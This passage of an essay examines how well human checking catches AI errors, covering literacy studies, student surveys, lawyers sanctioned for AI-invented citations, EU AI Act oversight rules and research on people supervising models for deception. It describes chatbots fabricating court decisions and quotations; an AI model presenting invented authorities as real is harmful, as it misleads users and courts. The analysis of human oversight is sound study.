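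Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". The experiments didn't give anyone a course, though, so they can't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. The literacy scores may also partly measure confidence. Someone who rates her knowledge of AI generously may also rate her test answers generously, however much she knows. Flanagin and Metzger's experienced web users claimed to verify more, but their answers may also partly reflect confidence.

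The cause hardly matters for a survey that asks people about their checking. If people who think they understand AI also overrate the work they do with it, their claims to have caught its mistakes deserve less weight than their expertise would seem to justify.

The study also recorded that most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question. Welsch took this to mean that they "blindly trusted the system". The prompt count doesn't establish that, because a person could read the answer, work through the logic and agree without typing anything more. Fernandes, another of the researchers, suggests that the AI should ask users to explain their reasoning further, which would at least produce something to examine.

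### Students working in teams

Self-reports can still be useful for comparing the same people in different situations. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 students at a US university through three individual and three team assignments in data analysis. After each assignment, the students ticked the ways they had verified a language model's output, or ticked that they hadn't. Their answers did not affect their grades.

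The paper reports that 12.2% did not verify in individual work and 32.6% did not in teams, but the first figure is a share of students and the second is a share of all the boxes they ticked. As a share of boxes, the rise is from 7.4% to 32.6%. Even that exaggerates the change, because it includes students who hadn't used a language model and so had nothing to verify, and there were far more of them in teams. In the first team assignment, 54 of the 92 students who answered had not used one.

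Among students who used a model, the share admitting that they hadn't verified its output rose from 3.7% in individual work to 8.1% in teams. Given the usage rates in the paper, that is nine out of 242 occasions in individual work and 15 out of 185 in teams. Eight of those 15 came from the first team assignment, in which students only had to pick a topic, write research questions and find possible data. The two later team assignments involved coding, like the individual ones, and their share was seven out of 147, or 4.8%, only slightly higher than in individual work.

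The way students said they checked did change. Those who used a model reported running tests on its output on 59.5% of occasions when working alone and 20.5% in teams. Leaving out the first team assignment, which required no code, raises the team figure only to about 22%. Nizamani and colleagues suggest that each team member assumes someone else will catch the errors, much like the social loafing that may have affected Skitka's pairs.

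The students may have divided up the testing rather than skipped it. If one person in a team of four runs the tests for everyone, the other three would truthfully leave that box blank. The number of students who test would fall by three quarters, but all the code would still be tested. The survey asked individuals what they had done, so it can't distinguish a team that skipped testing from one that gave the job to one member.

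The same students completed the same questionnaire when working alone and in teams, so exaggeration wouldn't explain the drop in testing if they overstated it by similar amounts each time. Nizamani and colleagues think that exaggeration would, if anything, have hidden part of the drop. That holds only if students felt at least as much pressure to look careful in teams as they did alone, and they may have felt less because teammates share the blame for a lapse.

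The first team assignment also gives a small reason to be cautious about the students' answers. Five students said they had run tests on the model's output, although the task involved no coding. They may have tried loading a dataset that the model suggested, which would be a sensible test, or they may have ticked the box because they usually ran tests.

### Surveys after a course

Most organisations that train people to use AI will judge the training by a survey, because it costs almost nothing. But a course can improve survey answers without improving the checking. Suppose 40% of staff say they usually verify AI output before a course and 70% say so afterwards. Some of those who changed their answer may have begun to verify, while others have only learned from the course that yes is the expected answer.

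People may also report less checking after training even though their checking has improved. A good course might teach them that rereading an answer, or asking the chatbot if it's sure, doesn't count as verification. An honest employee who used to count both would then report less checking than before, even if she had started to open more sources. The Melbourne survey may show a similar effect for rule-breaking. Employees reported using AI in ways that break company rules, such as uploading sensitive information, more often where the employer had a policy on generative AI (56%) than where it had none (33%). A policy makes it easier for employees to know when they have broken a rule, which could explain some of the difference, but policies may also provoke misuse, or employers may write them after misuse has occurred.

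Comparing trained and untrained people doesn't solve the problem if the trained people chose the training or were selected for it. Lockey and Gillespie, in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, write that in their research AI literacy and training are associated with more critical engagement and fewer errors. But 70% of people with high incomes in the Melbourne survey had some AI training, compared with 18% of those with low incomes. Better-paid people may have more time to check or know more about the subject, and either would produce the same association even if the training did nothing.

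"Fewer errors" is also ambiguous when people report their own errors. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but they could report only the mistakes that they or someone else had noticed. An employee who never checks may believe she has made none. If a course made her start checking, she might report more errors after the course than before it.

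Nizamani, Lee and colleagues studied a course that taught students how language models work and how to judge their reliability. After every assignment, students reported how they had verified the output of any model they used. Because they were describing a specific piece of work they had just finished, their answers should contain fewer memory errors than those in a typical workplace survey. Most said they had verified the output, usually in more than one way. They tended to report running tests on structured tasks and searching the web on open-ended ones, so they weren't just giving the same answers each week.

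Every student took the course, so there was no comparison group, and nobody recorded how students checked AI output. Of the 332 students who had agreed to take part, the analysis covers only the 211 who completed all seven assignments and their surveys, and they may well be more diligent with AI too. The results show that students who had learned about verification could name suitable methods and said they used them, but not whether the course caused any of the checking or whether the checks would have exposed an error.

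A programme could learn more, at little extra cost, by giving trained and untrained staff the same short task a month later, with a few errors planted in the AI's output. It could then record which errors they correct and which correct statements they reject. The survey would still be useful, because if staff miss the errors, their answers could help explain whether they had forgotten the lesson, lacked the time, or believed they had checked.

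## Lawyers and invented citations

Litigation comes close to a test with planted errors. If a lawyer files a brief citing a case that an AI invented, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find the mistake, and the judge may describe it in a public ruling.

Lawyers also have stronger reasons to check than almost anyone in the experiments, including a professional duty to verify what they sign. Looking up a case in a legal database takes about a minute and usually settles whether the case exists, so in the earlier formula *c* is low and *d* is high. The loss, *L*, can include being fined and losing a client's case. It's hard to blame failures under these conditions on the difficulty of checking.

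It's also hard to blame these failures on ignorance, because the first big one became famous. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that don't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings run by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records that the lawyers stood by the decisions when the other side and the court questioned them. They submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion.

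The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the *Mata* story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). Lawyers very likely knew about the case, since other courts had cited the ruling more than 260 times by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### The count

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. He generally leaves out mere allegations, but makes exceptions at his discretion. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

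The entries seem fairly reliable. A researcher for Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, examined 117 US entries listed as involving lawyers or their staff and excluded only three. Two were about people representing themselves, and one was a duplicate.

Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. His list is looser than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed cases.

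These shares don't show which group is more careless, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI. People representing themselves have no professional training and may have no access to a legal database, so the lawyers' entries are the better test of whether duties and warnings work. By Vaquill's count, those entries rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

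### A firm that already had the rule

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge to apologise for AI hallucinations in the motion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the substance of his letter.

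The firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished. The modules covered invented cases, inaccurate quotations and the trouble such errors had caused elsewhere, and included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also required lawyers to independently check every answer and citation from an AI, much the same instruction that Skitka's most successful group of students received.

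Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's ordinary citation review then missed the errors too. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

Dietderich didn't explain how either failure happened. In the first, nobody seems to have checked. In the second, a reviewer may have looked at the citations without taking them in, like some of the Berlin students, or a rushed team may have skipped the review. Time was short, since the bankruptcy filing came only the day before the motion, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

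In Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), Joe Patrice counts roughly 40 corrections across several documents. The errors include wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that don't appear in the cited cases. Dietderich attributed some of the errors to people rather than AI. The citation review may therefore have been weak for years, which would have mattered less when lawyers had to find a case before they could cite it.

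Afterwards the firm corrected the motion, rechecked its other filings in the case and began to investigate. Dietderich wrote that the firm was considering whether to improve its training and review, but he announced no new rule beyond the existing instruction to "verify everything".

Other firms have had similar failures. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three Butler Snow lawyers from a case over invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that she pointed to the firm's repeated warnings and policies as a reason to go beyond a fine and a reprimand.

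Gordon Rees, a firm whose lawyer had filed false citations in a hospital's bankruptcy, made a more specific change in September 2025, when it adopted a separate policy on checking citations. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* describes the policy as requiring a review of every brief. The firm also paid $55,721.20 in legal fees, according to the court opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The judge did not sanction the firm, but ordered it to give all its lawyers his opinion and the new policies. A mandatory review at least makes someone other than the author responsible for checking. But Sullivan & Cromwell already had a citation review, so having a policy that calls for one isn't enough.

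### Going back to the same tool

The Berlin students checked more thoroughly after one false diagnosis, but after an AI's failure, some lawyers have asked the same AI to help them out of trouble.

The lawyers in *Mata* did this when they submitted ChatGPT's copies of decisions it had invented. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes a British case in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons relied on a paragraph of the insolvency rules that an AI had made up. The firm then used AI to draft a letter explaining the mistake to the court, and that letter was also inaccurate, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). The judge also criticised two more senior lawyers for not checking the junior's work.

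An American lawyer had an even clearer warning, because his law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The filing still had seven quotations that misrepresented the cited rulings or didn't appear in them. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course about AI in legal practice, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

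Perhaps these lawyers thought of an invented quotation as a typing error, which is no longer a problem once somebody corrects it. The Berlin students couldn't ask the aid to repair its diagnosis. But lawyers who became more careful after a first mistake don't appear in later rulings, so we can't tell from these cases how common either reaction is.

Boies Schiller Flexner was embarrassed over AI errors in 2025, and the legal journalist David Lat writes that it later missed AI errors in a filing by lawyers it was working with. It then caught Sullivan & Cromwell's AI errors. The firm may have learned from experience, but litigators also routinely look for mistakes in another side's motion.

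### An order that relied on cases that don't exist

Judges can miss invented cases too. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals found in 2025 that the trial court's order had relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in Georgia. The appeals court threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

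A judge who signs a lawyer's draft is supposed to check it independently, but may assume that the lawyer has read the cases and that the other side would have objected to any error. Adding a second person didn't help Skitka's students, and it won't help in court if everyone relies on someone else to check. In the Georgia case, the error came to light because the wife appealed, but a party who can't afford an appeal remains bound by the order.

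Court documents can also make searching a legal database a less reliable way to catch fake cases. Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's fake decisions to his ruling in *Mata* as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first loaded its full text and linked the citations inside it, and some of those links led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Until then, a lawyer searching for the case might have found what looked like confirmation that it was real. UNC Law Library reports that both services now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented authorities and try to keep the fake citations from linking to anything.

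### What the count leaves out

The number of cases has risen since *Mata* despite the publicity, but that doesn't mean the publicity failed. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year and 100,000 two years later. If the share containing an invented case falls from 2% to 0.5%, the number of bad briefs still rises from 200 to 500, even though lawyers have become much less likely to file one. (All these figures are invented.)

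Nobody knows how often lawyers file invented citations. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares Charlotin's US cases with the roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 and finds one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. That rate shows how rare the cases in the headlines are, but it reveals little about how well lawyers check AI output, because most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI. Clio also notes that the count misses fake citations that nobody caught.

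Detection has probably improved as well, because opposing lawyers and judges now know to look for fake cases and have software to help them. Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so some of the growth in his count may come from better searching. He counts a firm that admits its mistake in a letter, as Sullivan & Cromwell did, only if the court then addresses the mistake in a decision.

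The record therefore shows only that duty, warnings and sanctions don't prevent every failure. They may have prevented thousands of others that don't appear in any ruling, because a lawyer remembered *Mata*, looked up the citation and deleted it before filing.

The same caution applies to the decline in cases in 2026. Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he's right, cases fell mostly because there were fewer errors to catch, and lawyers may be checking no more than before.

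Some of the fall may also disappear as he adds older decisions. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the November 2026 total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so he seems to have found about 230 of them later. The counts for the most recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

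A large firm could measure how well its lawyers check citations better than any public database can. It could save the AI's draft and the filed version of each brief, and have someone look up every citation in both. Comparing the two would show how many invented cases the lawyers had removed, including in briefs that never caused trouble.

### What the penalties punish

The penalties are public, but they're often mild. Of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, 158 had a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. These sums include legal fees as well as fines, but not any harm from news coverage. The database separately flagged a professional sanction in 116 entries.

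Judges also base the penalty partly on how the lawyer responds once someone notices the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Judge Castel likewise punished the lawyers in *Mata* for "doubling down" as well as for the original error. This sensibly discourages cover-ups, but it gives lawyers less reason to check before filing than the largest fines suggest. A penalty that depends on getting caught is also a weaker incentive than the payment for every right answer used in the experiments on rewards.

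Severe penalties can also punish the wrong person. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed case-ending sanctions over a lawyer's false citations, and that the lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000. When a judge ends a case this way, a client can lose a claim because the lawyer skipped a check that only the lawyer could have made.

### Certificates and automatic checks

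Some courts have responded by asking lawyers to state that they checked their citations. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined one firm's lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before the court for six months, and imposed a certification requirement on the firm for two years. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for everyone but rejected it.

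Critics of such rules point out that lawyers are already responsible for whatever they sign. Dietderich acknowledged that a local court rule made his firm responsible for the accuracy of its motion, and the firm filed it anyway. But a certificate names a particular act, so a lawyer who hasn't checked that the cases exist may hesitate to sign a statement that they do. That effect could fade once the statement becomes a standard paragraph at the end of every filing.

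There appears to be no published evidence yet on whether certificates reduce errors. Comparing the number of Florida rulings before and after the change could mislead, because court staff who enforce the rule will look harder for fake citations and find more of them.

Automatic citation checks require less vigilance from the user. A program extracts each citation from a draft, looks for it in a database of real cases and flags the ones it can't find. Products include BriefCatch's RealityCheck and PelAIkan, which Charlotin developed, so he has an interest in the subject beyond research. A firm that ran such a program on every draft would catch many invented cases even when the author forgot to check. Neither courts nor firms seem to have published results from doing this.

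The programs are less help with errors that involve real cases. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass a database search and may pass a quick skim. To catch that error, a lawyer has to read the case and compare it with the brief, which takes far longer than a minute. These errors are now a large part of the problem. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), the Fifth Circuit wrote in February that the problem often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law.

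Lawyers who buy a specialist product still need to read the cases it cites. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that AI research tools sold to lawyers hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools have probably improved since, but roughly 30 to 40 of the US lawyer entries in Charlotin's database name a legal product. A lawyer who gets an answer from AI inside a trusted legal database could easily assume the answer has already been checked.

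When an automatic checker correctly flags a fake citation, the lawyer still has to decide what to do with the statement of law it was meant to support. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the case with the largest penalty, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements that relied on them. The court called this a cover-up. A hurried lawyer could innocently do the same thing by deleting every flagged citation without checking whether the statement before it is true.

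## What user vigilance is worth as a safety layer

Sullivan & Cromwell recorded which lawyers had finished its AI training and instructed them in its manual to check every citation. The European Union's AI Act requires less of most organisations. From February 2025, Article 4 required companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026).

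An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 has since softened this duty (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, copied in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Commission had already advised that Article 4 doesn't oblige employers to measure what their staff know about AI.

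Two other articles cover high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust the output too much or without thinking, which the Act calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. The amendment postponed both sets of duties. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

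The three articles require evidence that someone has checked an output only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, border control and asylum. In other cases, companies asked to prove human oversight often "point to an organizational chart", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but such a log might show only when an overseer approved a recommendation, not whether she read the file first.

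In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias but doesn't require reducing it. They worry that providers will treat this as a duty to print a notice. They argue that the measures should have to work because the Act demands effective oversight, but admit that this would be hard to enforce. One accepted error doesn't show that an overseer was biased, and some questions, such as whether a shortlist is fair, may have no agreed right answer against which to check her decision. They expect courts to depend on experts, who might look for signs of inattention in the timing of overseers' decisions.

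The experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. All of Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and the airline pilots knew that a fire message alone didn't prove a fire. These articles don't ensure even that awareness for the man with the train ticket, because Article 4 covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, not its customers, and a refund chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk.

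### The arithmetic

Engineers often put several layers of protection between a fault and an accident, so that one can stop what another lets through. To see what a layer of watchful users adds, take the earlier *e* for the chance that an answer is wrong and *d* for the detection rate, and let *v* be the verification rate. Then

errors that get through = number of answers × *e* × (1 − *v* × *d*).

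Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and 50 are wrong. Users check 30% of the answers, about as often as people opened links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and catch 37% of the errors they check. They catch about 11% of the 50 errors, and 44 get through.

| Change | Wrong answers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 44 |
| Users check twice as many answers (60%) | 50 | 39 |
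| Users catch twice as many of the errors they check (74%) | 50 | 39 |
| Users check every answer | 50 | 32 |
| The developer halves the error rate | 25 | 22 |

Halving the model's error rate reduces missed errors more than getting every user to check everything. Doubling the amount of checking would work better than halving the error rate only if users already caught more than a third of all errors, because only then would the extra checking catch more errors than the better model would remove from those users miss.

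The last row may slightly overstate the developer's contribution, because a new model may stop making the obvious mistakes that users would have noticed anyway but still make the subtle ones. In the worst case, users catch none of the remaining 25 errors, so 25 get through instead of 22, which is still far fewer than 39.

### How many errors people catch

The 37% comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research with co-authors at Stanford, other universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled the work of supervising an AI, such as deciding whether a chatbot was being deceptive or whether a plan for a robot was dangerous.

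Some people answered alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from the model Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Shi and colleagues then took the most common answer among three people and compared it with the answer that Sonnet had given separately:

| | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |
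| Correct where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people who saw Sonnet's suggestions correctly answered far fewer of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would think the assistant was harmless. The pattern was the same when Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, while accuracy on questions where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

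Offering alternatives didn't help people who were drawn to a wrong answer. In the question set about lying chatbots, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. In those cases, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time, although they couldn't see which one was Sonnet's top answer.

Neither 36.7% nor 20.6% is quite a detection rate. The unassisted groups never saw Sonnet's answer, so their figure shows how often a group of three would reach the right answer by redoing the work. One person would probably do worse, though someone who got a different wrong answer would at least notice the disagreement. The assisted groups did see suggestions, but these could differ from the answers Sonnet gave in the separate test, where it could search the web for some of the questions.

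The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% may not be entirely due to the suggestions either, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. But the exact detection rate doesn't change the result much. At 20.6%, 47 of the 50 errors would get through instead of 44.

Other recent studies found somewhat higher rates. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 people spotted and correctly diagnosed 38% to 45% of flawed passages, depending on the design of the chatbot they had used. *EduPanel* (2026) comes closer to measuring a true detection rate, because experts saw an AI's ratings of teaching videos and said whether they agreed. They caught 44% of the planted errors.

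AI assistance can also help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing lawsuits in which the defendant hasn't responded. The reviewers had to confirm points such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over a quarter. A pointer to a date in a document is easy to test, as was the highlighted path through the maze, but a suggested answer to a question about deception is not.

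### Checking the wrong answers, and rejecting the right ones

The formula assumes that users check right and wrong answers equally often. That was nearly true of the people who opened links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If users were twice as likely to check a wrong answer as a right one, the same 300 checks would leave 39 errors instead of 44. Doubling the number of checks would have the same benefit but take more time.

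Users can also choose the wrong answers to check. If fluent wrong answers look safer than clumsy right ones, and users are half as likely to check the wrong ones, 47 errors get through. The errors that users don't think to check for may also be the hardest to recognise. In that case, the checking and recognition rates are both low for the same answers, and the formula is too optimistic.

It also leaves out the right answers that users reject. The experts in *EduPanel* wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. At their rates, users who checked 300 of the 1,000 answers would catch between six and seven errors and reject about 28 right answers. People who rely on their own judgement may do worse. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the groups working alone disagreed with about 24% of Sonnet's right answers. A user who disagreed that often and always preferred her own answer would get much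 less use from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time.

The earlier rule for when a check pays therefore needs another term. Let *f* be the chance that a check leads the user to reject a right answer, and *R* the loss from doing so. As before, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *R*.

With 5% of answers wrong and the experts' rates, even a check that takes no effort is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The man with the train ticket easily meets this condition, because if he wrongly doubts a correct deadline, he files his claim a little early. A doctor checking a cancer warning may not meet it, since dismissing a correct warning could do more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan. For legal citations, *f*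 should be close to zero, since looking up a real case rarely convinces anyone that it's fake.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 names only the bias towards accepting output, so a cautious provider may encourage overseers to reject too much. This would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about.

### When errors become rare

Shi and colleagues chose questions that are hard for models, which is partly why Sonnet got about 35% of them wrong in their study. People may catch a smaller share of errors when an AI is usually right.

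The same problem occurs in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Later research found similar effects among radiologists looking for cancer. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

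The second habit is partly sensible. Suppose users flag right and wrong answers at the same rates as the experts in *EduPanel*. If 5% of answers are wrong, about 19% of the answers they flag will be wrong. If 0.5% are wrong, that share falls to about 2%. A user who keeps checking answers she doubts and finding that the chatbot was right will learn to ignore her doubts.

Checking an answer differs from searching a picture, though. A user who compares a date with a timetable can recognise a mismatch however rare mismatches are, as long as she still looks and takes in what she sees. The rarity of errors should impair her detection more when she has to judge whether an argument or a diagnosis seems right.

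A more accurate chatbot is still safer on the whole. If wrong answers fall from 50 to five in 1,000, at most five get through, even if users stop checking. But users' checking would then add almost no protection. Much of the safety gain could also disappear if people responded by asking ten times as many questions, or by trusting the chatbot with decisions they used to take to a lawyer.

Because screeners rarely see real weapons, airports insert pictures of fake ones into X-ray scans and tell the screener afterwards that they were planted. An employer could plant errors in AI output in the same way, which would resemble the training by failure that worked in Berlin. The software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it, which is easier in a claims office than in a public chatbot.

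### Phishing lessons for 19,789 people

Employers have spent years training staff to be suspicious of phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Their experience may show what large-scale vigilance training can achieve. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation.

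Each employee received a fake phishing email about once a month. Anyone in the four training groups who clicked the link immediately saw a lesson. Some lessons were pages to read, and others asked questions. Some gave general advice, and others explained the warning signs in the email the employee had just fallen for. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error page.

Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Which email people received mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but nearly 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

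Over half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who had opened one without finishing it. People who finished a page of reading did no better than those who didn't, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because conscientious people both finish lessons and avoid bad links. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something.

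The 1.7-point figure is the effect of running the programme. Employees saw a lesson only if they clicked, so the figure includes many people in the training groups who received no training from the trial. An employer deciding whether to buy the programme needs this figure, but it doesn't show how well a lesson works for people who study it.

All employees also had to take a general security course every year, which is closer to what many firms do about AI literacy. Those who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. Because everyone was supposed to take the course, this comparison can't rule out that it helped them all equally and permanently. That seems unlikely, because other studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that security quiz scores fall back within months.

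The comparison between phishing and AI holds for attention. Employees use both email and chatbots to get other work done, and a lesson has to change what they do weeks later, without a reminder. Laboratory studies of phishing training mostly found clear benefits, but their volunteers had set aside time to learn. Most of the AI studies have also used volunteers.

The comparison with phishing training holds less well for the content of the lessons. A phishing email often has a visible warning sign, such as a strange address, while a wrong refund deadline from a chatbot may have none. Attackers also choose messages that work and can change them when people learn to spot them, whereas a chatbot's mistakes aren't usually designed to get past a particular lesson. And the trial counted clicks on fake emails but not real emails that people ignored, so it can't show whether trained staff became better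 judges or just warier.

Phishing and chatbot errors differ most in how their harm adds up. One click can let an attacker into a hospital's network, so cutting clicks from 1,000 to about 900, roughly the reduction in this trial, may not keep the attacker out. But each chatbot error that a user catches usually prevents a loss, whatever other users do. A 1.7-point effect could therefore be worth more for AI than for phishing.

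Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money may get more from technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. A password manager works even when the employee isn't suspicious, just as an automatic citation checker works even when the lawyer doesn't remember *Mata*.

### What users can add

Vigilance is worth having even at the modest rates in the example. A service that gave 100 million answers a day would produce five million errors, and its users would catch about 555,000 of them. That figure includes all the checking people do, and there is little evidence on how much of that checking the line of grey text causes. If the text did prevent that many errors, a company would be foolish to remove it.

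Users also have information that the system lacks. The man knows what kind of ticket he bought and that his train was cancelled. If he leaves these facts out of his question, even a perfect model may give an answer that is wrong for him, and only he can notice. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, lists sensitivity to individual circumstances among the main arguments for human oversight, along with correcting errors and having someone to hold accountable.

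People's mistakes also differ from a model's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.60 between their errors, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. If someone could pick the right answer whenever either source had it, a person and a model together would score 78% to 79%, and the two models 75%. A second model is cheaper than a person and doesn't get bored, but it is more likely than a person to repeat the first model's mistakes.

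Nobody yet knows how to get that benefit reliably. Shi and colleagues tested 260 setups in which a program chose between the person's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each setup, the results averaged 0.3 points lower than always using whichever source was better overall.

Some checks are easy enough for users to do well. Working alone, the groups correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans. If users caught nine in ten of the errors they checked, checking 30% of answers would stop about 13 of the 50 errors instead of five or six. Asking people to check is reasonable for tasks like this one, even though the average detection rate is lower.

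A user who reports an error can also protect others. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong deadline to 1,000 passengers. If 11% of them catch it and each of those has a 1% chance of telling the train company, there is about a two in three chance that the company hears of it at least once and can correct the answer for everyone. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that quick reports from a few employees can help defend a whole organisation against a phishing campaign. Vigilance may be more useful for finding repeated errors than for protecting each user, provided that somebody reads the reports.

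### Who gets the blame

Critics object that telling users to check moves the blame onto them. A company can sell a product that makes mistakes, print a warning, and then say the customer should have known better. It is fair to hold lawyers responsible for invented citations, but the man with the train ticket doesn't have their training or their duty to check.

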